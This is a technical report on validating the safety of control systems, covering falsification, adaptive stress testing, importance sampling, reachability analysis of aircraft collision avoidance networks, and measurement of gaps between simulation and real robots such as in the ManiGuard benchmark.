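Random runs are an inefficient way to learn about rare failures because nearly all the runs end safely. To estimate a failure probability of about $10^{-r}$ to within 10%, a tester needs about $10^{r+2}$ random runs, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). A failure probability of one in a million would therefore take about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 would fail. Directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three goals for this kind of testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how likely failure is.

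### Falsification of a lane change

Falsification tries to find a run in which the controller violates a safety constraint. The tester writes the constraint as a safety margin and sets a range for everything that may vary between runs, such as the starting state, the parameters and the disturbances. An optimisation algorithm picks values from these ranges, runs the simulator, records the margin, then picks new values that are likely to lower it. A run with a negative margin is a counterexample, which engineers can replay and study.

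An invented lane change, simpler than the published one, is easy to follow by hand. A car must move 3.6 metres sideways into the next lane. Its controller accelerates the car sideways at 1.6 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, then slows the sideways motion at the same rate until it stops, which normally takes another 1.5 seconds. At time $t$ the road turns slippery, and from then on the tyres can deliver a sideways acceleration of at most $c$. A barrier stands at the far edge of the new lane, so the car's centre may overshoot the lane's centre by at most 0.9 metres. If the road changes in the second half of the manoeuvre and $c$ is below 1.6, the safety margin is

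$$m = 0.9 - 0.8\,(3 - t)^2\left(\frac{1.6}{c} - 1\right).$$

A simple optimiser changes one variable at a time and keeps each change that lowers the margin:

| Run | Time of change $t$ (s) | Remaining grip $c$ (m/s²) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.04 |

The fourth run hits the barrier. Further search would show that the worst moment is $t = 1.5$, when the car is moving sideways fastest. Any grip below about 1.07 m/s² at that moment would cause a crash, and grip on ice can easily be that low.

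Random testing would also have found this failure. If the tester draws $t$ uniformly between 0 and 3 seconds and $c$ uniformly between 0.8 and 4, about one run in 80 crashes. If a crash also required a gust and a steering delay, each within a particular tenth of its range, only about one random run in 8,000 would crash. An optimiser could still reduce the margin step by step, provided the margin responds to all four variables.

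That condition can fail even in the simple version. Whenever $c$ is 1.6 or more, which is three quarters of its range, the car has all the grip it needs and the margin is exactly 0.9. An optimiser that starts at $c = 3$ therefore gets the same margin whichever way it moves. The tester can fix this by adding the unused grip, $c - 1.6$, to the score, because the unused grip falls steadily as the road gets more slippery.

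### Scores that mislead the search

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much a poor score can cost. They trained four controllers that fail rarely, and counted each one's failures in 100,000 random tests. Then they ran several search methods 20 times each and recorded how many tests each needed to find its first failure. These are some of the averages:

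| | Cart and pole | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz (guided mainly by low reward) | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model (a neural network generates the tests) | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| PRT (hardest tasks first, the rest spread evenly) | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

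On the cart and pole, the reward-guided search took nearly five times as many tests as random testing. The reward there is the number of steps the pole stays up, up to 500, so every successful run earns exactly 500, which gives the search no way to rank them. The largest angle the pole reaches would be a better score because it differs between successful runs. On the lunar lander, some safe landings earn low rewards, which draws the search away from the failures.

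On the mountain car task, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, low-reward runs surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests after analysing 2,000 successful runs. When those runs are counted, it did about as well as random testing.

PRT, which Lin and colleagues designed, begins with the conditions a person would expect to be hardest, such as a cart that starts far from the centre and moves fast. This works well when the person guesses correctly. For the mountain car, the guess was slightly wrong and the search took longer. For the humanoid, PRT's lead over two of the other methods was not statistically significant.

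### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest margin tends to return extreme conditions, since a stronger push usually does more harm. Engineers can then dismiss the failures as unrealistic. Adaptive stress testing meets this objection by searching for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem with the roles reversed: the controller under test stays fixed, and the learner chooses the disturbances. Its objective is

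$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure},$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ when the simulator is in state $s_t$. The learner receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

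The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, so it guides the learner before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so among failures the most likely one earns the highest total. The bonus $R_E$ must be large enough to make failures score higher than safe runs. With $R_E = 0$, a failure whose logarithms sum to −40 scores worse than a safe run with a sum of −10 and a miss distance of 20, so the learner would prefer the safe run.

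To see what the likelihood term does, suppose that a car meets nine gusts of wind, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and hits the barrier if they add up to 6. A single gust of 6 followed by eight calm steps has a log-likelihood of $-6^2/2 = -18$, leaving out a constant. Nine gusts of two thirds each have a log-likelihood of $-9 \times (2/3)^2/2 = -2$, which makes them $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, times as likely. An engineer may reasonably ignore the single enormous gust, but a moderate wind that keeps blowing from one side is ordinary.

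Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learner controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice, and a statistical model built from radar data supplied the likelihoods. The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated paths for each, and from 25 of 100 with three aircraft, using 1,000 paths for each. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

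In some of the three-aircraft failures, ACAS X told all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. Its developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the search's success rate, not a failure probability. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% of about six million simulated encounters cited by Lee and colleagues. Search results can still support a comparison between two systems if both are searched in the same way. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for paths on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, from 10 starting situations, and 39 on which only TCAS failed, from 22.

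The method also works outside aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to maritime systems.

The likelihoods are only as accurate as the model of the disturbances. In some of the ACAS X failures, a pilot flying level suddenly swerves towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judge these failures to be even rarer than their model predicts, because the model leaves out the traffic alerts that pilots receive beforehand. A likelihood score also doesn't show whether the simulated physics is right. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that failures found in a simulator often do not transfer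 to the real system. Its method uses a few tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, and it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

### Importance sampling: from failures to a probability

A directed search produces too many failures, so dividing failures by runs gives a number that is far too high. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws conditions $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, and gives each failure a weight, which is the probability of its conditions under the real distribution $p$ divided by their probability under $q$:

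$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure, because weighting by $p/q$ then cancels the effect of sampling from $q$.

Suppose that one trip in 1,000 meets ice. The tester makes half of 1,000 simulated runs icy and sees these results:

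| Road | Share of real trips | Runs | Weight per run | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.1% | 500 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 99.9% | 500 | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure probability is $0.2/1000 = 0.0002$, or one trip in 5,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Random sampling would need about 500,000 runs for the same precision. If better weather data show that ice is three times as common as assumed, the tester can triple the icy weight and get a new estimate of 0.0006 without running the simulator again.

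The danger is that the controller may fail where the tester didn't expect it to. A single failure on a dry road would add 1.998 to the weighted total and make the estimate 11 times higher. If the tester had simulated only icy roads, the tests could not have found any failures on dry roads, and the estimate would have been too low with no sign of the error.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit this danger by always drawing some runs from the real distribution:

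$$q(x) = \alpha\, s(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, p(x).$$

The distribution $s$ concentrates on a region where a Gaussian process predicts failures. Because no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, Dietrich and colleagues can prove an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply here because it requires yes-or-no counts, and these failures are weighted.

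They tested the method on starting states that a simplified model had declared safe. For a car with adaptive cruise control, the simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s² and the test used 3 m/s². The true failure probability was about 0.85%, and the importance-sampling bound approached it faster than the bound from random runs. For a drone with 12 state variables, the true failure probability was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave a bound of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it. The predicted failure region missed some of the drone's failures, which reduces the benefit of importance sampling. Both failure probabilities are around 1%, so these experiments provide little evidence about the one-in-a-million failures for which the method is most needed.

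Some versions refine $q$ over several rounds, moving it towards the failures found so far. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), this refinement becomes less stable when the failures lie in several separate regions. Once $q$ is concentrated on one region, it rarely samples the others, and any failure sampled there has a large weight.

### Small errors in what the controller observes

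A search can also alter the controller's measurements without changing the system itself. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, did this with controllers that had almost no violations in ordinary simulation. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a safety cost when it crosses one or exceeds a speed limit. At each step, an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.05. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, over five training seeds with 50 episodes each.

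| Training | No errors | Errors that change the action most | Errors that maximise cost | Errors that maximise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| With random errors | 0 | 0.28 | 183.8 | 183.9 |
| With a penalty for reacting to errors | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| With cost-maximising errors | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |

In the last column, the attacker helps the controller earn reward. A controller trained under a safety constraint gives up some reward to stay safe, in this case by holding its speed down, so errors that lead it to collect that reward also lead it over the speed limit. The car's average reward rose from 561 to 625 under this attack, so somebody monitoring only its performance would have seen an improvement.

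Training with random errors gave almost no protection, while training against the worst errors removed nearly all the violations. The controller trained against the worst errors earned about 10% less reward when there were no errors.

In these attacks, the attacker uses the trained networks to choose the most harmful error at every step. Independent random errors would almost never produce such a sequence, so the attacks do not model ordinary sensor noise. A miscalibrated sensor, however, errs in the same direction at every step. A likelihood score that assumes independent errors would assign such a run almost no probability, even though one faulty part is enough to cause it.

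Some researchers feed the results of a search back into training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates two boundaries around the states in which a controller is safe, one cautious and one generous. A neural network then generates states between the two, where the controller's safety is in doubt, and training continues from those states. For a simulated ant, the lower bound on the violation probability fell from 11% to 9% and the upper bound from 41% to 18%. For a cart and pole, the lower bound fell from 21% to 10% and the upper bound from 48% to 15%. Standard training left upper bounds of 45% for the ant and 43% for the cart and pole. The improvement is substantial, but if the lower bounds are right, both refined controllers still violate their constraints in at least roughly one run in ten.

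### When a search finds nothing

Finding a failure shows that the controller can fail in the simulator, but a search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 two-aircraft situations, and they note that in each case either none was possible from that starting point or the search missed it. In their timing experiment, the search kept finding more near-collisions as they gave it more computing time, so at least some of its earlier empty results were misses.

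A search can find only the failures inside its search space. In the invented lane change, a tester who considers only grip above 1.1 m/s² will never find a crash, however long the search runs, because the failures begin when grip falls to 1.07 m/s².

The search method matters just as much. In Liu and colleagues' table, the controller trained with a penalty for reacting to errors has a cost of zero under the first attack, so a tester who used only that attack could have reported finding no harmful errors. The cost-maximising attack, with the same limit on the size of the errors, raises the controller's average cost to 13.8.

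Testers can measure a search method's sensitivity by planting faults, such as making the controller brake slightly too late, and counting how many the search finds. Suppose a tester puts the chance of a comparable real fault at 50% before the search. If the method finds 90% of planted faults, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the method finds only 5% of them, the same result lowers the chance only to 49%.

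The lower figure is realistic. On the mountain car, 19 of G-Model's 20 searches found no failures in 100,000 tests, although the controller fails in about one random test in 1,800. The same number of random tests without a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure probability. G-Model's tests give no such bound, because they aren't random draws from the operating conditions. Planted faults may also be easier to find than the faults developers make by accident.

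### Reachability: exhaustive search

When a search finds no failures, reachability analysis can prove that none exist in the model, because it follows whole sets of states instead of single runs. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so a program calculates larger sets that certainly contain them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) uses this approach to check whether a near-collision is reachable. If the larger sets contain no near-collision, the modelled system cannot reach one. If they do contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the near-collision may lie outside the exact sets.

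*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) presents a way to avoid these false alarms. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, gives instructions to turn. Its designers had proposed replacing a large table of instructions with 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping the earlier states in which the networks would have given the instruction that led there. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. If no backward path reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the rounded system is safe.

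The simulated conditions were easy for the networks: perfect sensors, instant obedience to their commands, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. The search still found a near-collision, usually within a minute, and the near-collision happened again in a replay on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the networks turned it back into danger.

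Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This time the search finished after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes without finding a failure, which proves that the rounded system is safe in that range. At 964 feet per second, just below the range, they found another failure in the original networks.

For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches averaged 17 failures. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so roughly 93% of batches would contain none. A tester whose batch contained no failures could correctly report a failure probability below two in a million for these random encounters, but would be wrong to conclude that the system never fails. The random failures in the second kind of encounter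 were also unrepresentative, since they all occurred with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, while the backward search found a failure at 964.

The proof covers only the networks with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran note that the original networks could still be unsafe when the rounded ones are safe. The analysis also checks for a near-collision only once per second. It could miss one between checks, because two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that the method could be extended to cover the time between checks, but this would enlarge the sets.

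## Comparing simulation with the real system

Proofs, random runs, directed search and reachability analysis all describe a controller inside a model. How well their results apply to the physical system depends on the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how the controller behaves in simulation and on that system. Measuring the gap requires running the controller in both. This is expensive, but a few dozen paired runs can reveal errors that millions of simulated runs would miss.

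### Where the gap comes from

| Source | Example | Result on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | A drone carries a heavier battery than the model assumes | It climbs more slowly and clears a wall by less |
| Missing dynamics | Tyres slip in a tight bend, or a long robot arm flexes as it stops | The car runs wide, or the arm's tip swings past its target |
| Delay | Steering responds 0.2 seconds after the command | At 20 metres per second, the car travels 4 metres before it starts to turn |
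| Sensor error | A camera places the car 0.1 metres too far left | The controller keeps the car 0.1 metres right of the lane's centre |
| Contact | A gripper touches a glass slightly off centre | The glass tips over, where the simulated glass slid |
| Other agents | Simulated drivers always brake to let the car in | A real driver speeds up |

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) adds a less familiar example, the dead band, which is a range of small commands that a motor ignores.

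Feedback hides many of these errors. If a cart's motor is 20% weaker than the model assumes, the controller still measures the remaining distance and keeps driving until the cart arrives. This is why controllers trained in imperfect simulators often work at all. But feedback can also amplify an error, and delay is the standard example. Suppose that a cart is a distance $x$ from its target and the controller drives it back at a speed of $kx$. Without delay, any positive $k$ works, and a larger one gets the cart there sooner. With a delay of $\tau$ seconds the equation becomes

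$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t - \tau),$$

and the cart settles only if $k\tau < \pi/2$. For $k = 4$ per second, the limit is a delay of 0.39 seconds. With a delay of half a second, the cart overshoots its target by more each time. A simulator without delay would show a cart that always settles, and would favour exactly the large values of $k$ that fail first on the real one.

### Randomised parameters

Designers usually handle uncertainty about a simulator with domain randomisation. They give each uncertain parameter a range, draw many versions of the simulator from those ranges, and train or test the controller on all of them. This works well for errors that the ranges cover. For example, a controller that has flown a thousand simulated drones of different weights should cope with a slightly heavy battery.

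Randomizing a simulator's parameters covers only the variations the designer thought to include. In the cart's delay-free simulator, a tester could vary $k$ by 50% up or down and the cart would still settle in every run. The failures appear as soon as the tester randomizes delay too. Random pushes partly compensate for such omissions because they can represent forces that nobody has identified. But a delay produces errors that depend on the controller's recent actions, which independent random pushes rarely reproduce.

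Averaging over simulators can also hide a violation in one of them. Domain randomisation for safe reinforcement learning normally requires the average cost over all the simulators to stay within the budget. If a controller has a cost of 0 on dry roads, 0 on wet roads and 3 on ice, and the designer treats the three as equally likely, its average cost is 1. The controller would meet a budget of 1, even though its cost on ice is three times that.

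As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give an example in which even small errors make the method fail. A controller chooses once between two actions, A and B. Each may lead to a state that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage at every later step. Otherwise, nothing more happens. With an error size of 0.1, the probabilities of reaching the damaging state are:

| Action | Every simulator | Reality | Highest probability the budget allows |
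|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training selects controller A because it earns more reward than controller B and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On the real system, A exceeds the budget and only B is safe. Every simulator is within 0.1 of the truth, but they all err in the same direction, so sampling more simulators doesn't help.

### ManiGuard: matched tasks in simulation and on hardware

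The direct way to test a simulator is to run the same controllers on the same tasks in simulation and on the real system. Peng, Wang and colleagues did this with a Franka robot arm in *ManiGuard* (August 2026). Their controllers are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. These models learned the tasks by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so for this report the results are evidence only about simulators.

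The full benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks, each with an original version and four altered ones. A program checks every simulated step against the task's safety rules, for example that no object may topple or fall. It reads object positions and contacts directly from the simulator. The run continues after a violation, so a controller can break a safety rule and still complete the task.

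Peng and colleagues compared simulation with hardware using their three strongest controllers on two tasks. In the clutter task, the arm must lift one object out of crowded tableware. In the drawer task, it must open a drawer without knocking anything over. They tested each controller on each task in its original scene and in shifted scenes, where half the runs changed the target's appearance and half moved the objects. They ran each of the twelve combinations of controller, task and scene type 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm.

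Across the twelve cells, the simulated and physical rates had a correlation of 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, which means finishing the task without a violation. (A correlation of 1 means that the two rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) Simulation also ranked the three controllers by safe success in the same order as hardware did, for both tasks and both kinds of scene. For violations, the correlation was 0.09. The counts show how badly the two disagree:

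| Task and scene | π0.5: simulated / real violations | π0: simulated / real violations | GR00T N1.6: simulated / real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, shifted | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, shifted | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

Among the six drawer cells alone, the correlation is 0.02. The low overall figure is therefore not caused by the clutter task, where the simulated values are all zero and a constant can't correlate with anything.

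The type of scene matters much more. The simulator was a fair guide to violations in the original scenes, which the controllers had trained on, but a very poor one in the shifted scenes. In the original scenes, there were 27 violations in 180 simulated runs, against 33 on the real arm. In the shifted scenes, there were 19 in simulation and 90 on the real arm, so a slight shift reduced simulated violations but nearly tripled real ones. The correlation is 0.79 over the six original cells and −0.80 over the six shifted ones. Six points are too few to trust either value, but both are consistent with the totals.

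The clutter result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on large numbers of simulated runs. In the full benchmark, the fine-tuned π0.5 controller completed 825 simulated clutter runs across 55 tasks, including altered versions, without a violation. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be about 0.4%. On the real arm, it broke a rule in 17 of 30 shifted runs. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager's allowance for simulator error would have to be more than 50 percentage points to cover this difference.

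Success transfers better than safety, probably because it depends largely on geometry, such as whether the arm reaches the right object, while violations depend on light, accidental contacts. Simulators are worst at predicting the effects of such contacts, such as whether a brushed glass wobbles or falls. The simulated tableware may also have been too hard to knock over, since none of the benchmark's seven controllers ever broke a rule in the clutter task.

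The comparison has serious limits. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, each task had one physical scene, and the 30 original-scene runs repeated the same setup. A human operator judged the hardware runs because the checking program needs data available only in simulation. The operator may have been stricter than the program, but strictness alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, since the totals nearly agree in the original scenes. The physical shifts may also have been harsher than the simulated ones.

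GR00T's result in the drawer task was an exception, with violations falling from 21 to 4 when the real scene shifted. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that GR00T improved, because in 25 of the 30 shifted runs it broke no rule but also didn't finish the task.

### Safety through inaction

Controllers that barely work can still score well on safety in the ManiGuard benchmark, since even a robot arm with its power off would never break a rule. Peng and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf models before any training on the benchmark's tasks. The models were "safe" in 78% to 83% of runs but succeeded in at most 1.8%.

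To separate caution from incompetence, Peng and colleagues count a run as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The overall violation rate is then a product:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

These are the results in the original simulated scenes, averaged over all the task families:

| Controller | Runs engaged | Violations among engaged runs | Violations among all runs |
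|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, off the shelf | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 21% | 18% |
| π0, off the shelf | 56% | 30% | 17% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 96% | 25% | 24% |
| SmolVLA, off the shelf | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 42% | 37% |

In between half and four fifths of their safe runs, the off-the-shelf models never touched a relevant object. Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations made every model less likely to break a rule once it touched one. But the overall violation rate rose for π0 and SmolVLA because they touched relevant objects in far more runs. A reader who saw only the overall rate would conclude that fine-tuning had made two of the three models more dangerous, and in one sense it had, since a robot that does more has more chances to break things.

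Dividing by engaged runs gives no credit to a controller that correctly leaves a dangerous task alone, and too much to one that engages only with easy tasks. Safe success avoids both problems when every task has a safe solution. The fine-tuned controllers achieved safe success in 7.5% to 29.8% of runs. They broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs, so task success isn't a substitute for a safety measurement either.

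The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, as with Goodall's hopping robot. A safety rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much of the task the controller did.

### Measuring the gap step by step

ManiGuard compares rates over whole groups of runs. A more detailed comparison gives the simulator and the machine the same starting state and the same command, and measures how far apart they end up. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, turned this into a procedure that later work builds on:

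1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and record its state one model step later.
2. Calculate where the model would put it from the same start with the same command. The distance between the two results is the discrepancy.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and keep the largest discrepancy, $\Lambda$.
4. Attach a probability. With confidence $1 - (1-\epsilon)^N$, the discrepancy in a further random trial is at most $\Lambda$ with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. (This is the arithmetic of the zero-failure bound, with "larger than $\Lambda$" as the failure.)
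5. Enlarge the model by adding a disturbance of size up to $\Lambda$ at every step.
6. Test the controller on the enlarged model, and redesign it if it fails.

They applied this to two very different machines, using the same crude model for both, a point with a heading that moves forward and turns exactly as commanded. One was a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and the other was a four-legged robot whose existing walking controller carried out the commands. For the wheeled robot, 600 trials gave a gap of 0.198, which covers 99.5% of further trials with 95% confidence. Another 2,400 trials were consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, 100 trials gave 97% coverage.

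Akella and colleagues then tuned an obstacle-avoiding controller for each enlarged model until 300 random simulated runs supported a 99% probability of success. On hardware, the wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10, with random obstacle layouts and no further tuning. Those runs alone are consistent with failure probabilities of up to 7% for the wheeled robot and 26% for the four-legged one. The procedure is meant to add confidence, but how much it adds depends on two weak points in the procedure.

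The probability in step 4 applies to a single time step, but the obstacle runs lasted up to 200. If the time steps were independent, a 99.5% bound would fail at least once in about 63% of 200-step runs. One slightly larger error may do no harm, but the single-step probability doesn't guarantee that the bound will hold for a whole run.

The more serious weakness is in how steps 5 and 6 use the disturbance. Akella and colleagues prove that the robot's next state probably lies in the enlarged region, but they then test the controller with disturbances drawn at random from that region, independently at each step. Such errors largely cancel, so the tests can miss the effect of real errors, which often build up. A robot that drifts one centimetre to the left at every step is a metre off course after 100 steps. If each step's drift is randomly left or right, the robot is typically about 10 centimetres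 off. Treating the disturbance as a worst case, as the barrier-function proofs do with $D$, would fix this but make the controller more cautious.

The wheeled robot's gap of 0.198 suggests that its errors had a pattern. The gap combines metres and radians, but the robot moves less than 7 millimetres per step at top speed, so nearly all of the gap must be an error in heading. The fastest turn changes the heading by about 0.104 radians per step. If the robot was still turning one way when told to turn the other, its heading would be off by about 0.2 radians, so the largest discrepancy may well have been caused by a delay.

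### From a simulated margin to a real one

Engineers can avoid the per-step problem by pairing whole runs. Suppose a real car drives 59 randomly chosen stretches of dry motorway under its final controller, and a simulator repeats each drive from the same starting state at the same speed. For each pair, the engineers record the greatest distance between the real and simulated cars at any moment. The largest of the 59 distances is 0.12 metres. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of further pairs will stay within 0.12 metres.

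If a simulated run has a safety margin of 0.30 metres, the matching real run then has a margin of at least

$$0.30 - 0.12 = 0.18 \text{ metres},$$

because moving the car by at most 0.12 metres can't bring it more than 0.12 metres closer to the edge of the lane. The subtraction fails for the 5% of pairs that the bound doesn't cover.

This bound can be combined with a large batch of simulated runs. If 299 random simulated runs all have margins of at least 0.30 metres, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of further simulated runs will fall below that. Adding the two failure probabilities gives at most 6%, and adding the two chances of a wrong bound gives at most 10%. So with at least 90% confidence, at least 94% of real runs will have a margin of 0.18 metres or more. More simulated runs could remove at most one of those six percentage points, and the other five depend on the number of real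 drives.

These results hold only for conditions like the ones the engineers sampled. If the simulator's tyre model is poor on wet asphalt, the gap there might be 0.35 metres, which would make the guaranteed margin −0.05 metres. The engineers couldn't detect this from the dry-road data. The result also applies to only one controller, because a more aggressive one might drive the car into states where the simulator is less accurate. But the measurements in the per-step method of Akella and colleagues don't involve the final controller, so engineers can reuse them for any controller whose states and commands resemble the sampled ones.

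### Gaps that depend on the situation

A single bound on the simulation gap has to cover the worst situation, so if the simulator is least accurate in tight bends, the bound is larger than necessary for a car driving straight. A simulation-gap function $\gamma(x, u)$ instead gives a separate bound for each state $x$ and command $u$. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to produce this function. They compare the simulator with the real system on a fine grid of states and commands, train the network so that its output stays above every measured discrepancy, and then add a margin to cover the points in between. The margin depends on how quickly the discrepancy and the network's output can change.

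On a robot that can drive in any direction, a controller designed using the simple model hit an obstacle, while one designed using the gap function didn't. But the allowance is large. For one coordinate, the printed values give a learned gap of up to 0.11 and an allowance of about 0.20, for a total of about 0.31 metres per step. The robot can move only 0.30 metres per step in that direction, so a worst-case disturbance of that size would be too large for the controller to counteract. A finer grid would shrink the allowance, though collecting the data and training had already taken about a day and a half.

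The 2026 paper by Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap deals with simulators that include random noise. An earlier controller, designed with a gap function that ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state, so a report showing only one run could easily have missed the problem. The new method repeats each measurement 1,000 times, bounds the gap between the model and the simulator's average behaviour, and redesigns the controller. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that starting state.

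The accompanying "95.95% guarantee" is a confidence level for the estimated gap, not the chance that a run is safe. It concerns the average path, which can run safely down the middle of a corridor even when half the robots hit the left wall and half hit the right. The proof bounds the sampling error for one state and command at a time, so a statement about all of them at once would need a stricter bound. The printed gap of 0.112 metres per coordinate is about eleven times the distance the robot can travel in one step. No controller could guarantee to avoid obstacles against a worst-case disturbance that large, so the design step probably used other values.

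Both of these papers compare a simple model with a detailed simulator and leave real data to future work, so neither measures a gap to reality, despite its title. The approach is still useful because engineers can easily use a detailed simulator to discover that a simple model is wrong. But the measured gap excludes whatever the detailed simulator leaves out, which an engineer must measure separately.

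### Training for the gap

Some researchers build an allowance for the gap into training. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, starts from an inequality between the real and simulated costs of a controller:

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}.$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the randomised simulators, and $\bar{D}$ is the average distance between the simulated and real next states. $L$ limits how much the expected future cost changes when the state moves by one unit, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An error of size $\bar{D}$ at one step changes the future cost by at most $L\bar{D}$, and summing these changes over all later steps, with discounting, gives the factor in front of $\bar{D}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is 99 times $L$. If $L = 1$ per metre, an average error of half a centimetre per step could add 0.5 to the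 cost.

If training keeps the whole right-hand side within the budget, the real cost is within it too. $\bar{D}$ is unknown without real data, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At each training step, several randomly drawn simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and SPiDR adds the variance of their predictions, multiplied by a constant, to the safety cost. The controller therefore learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ.

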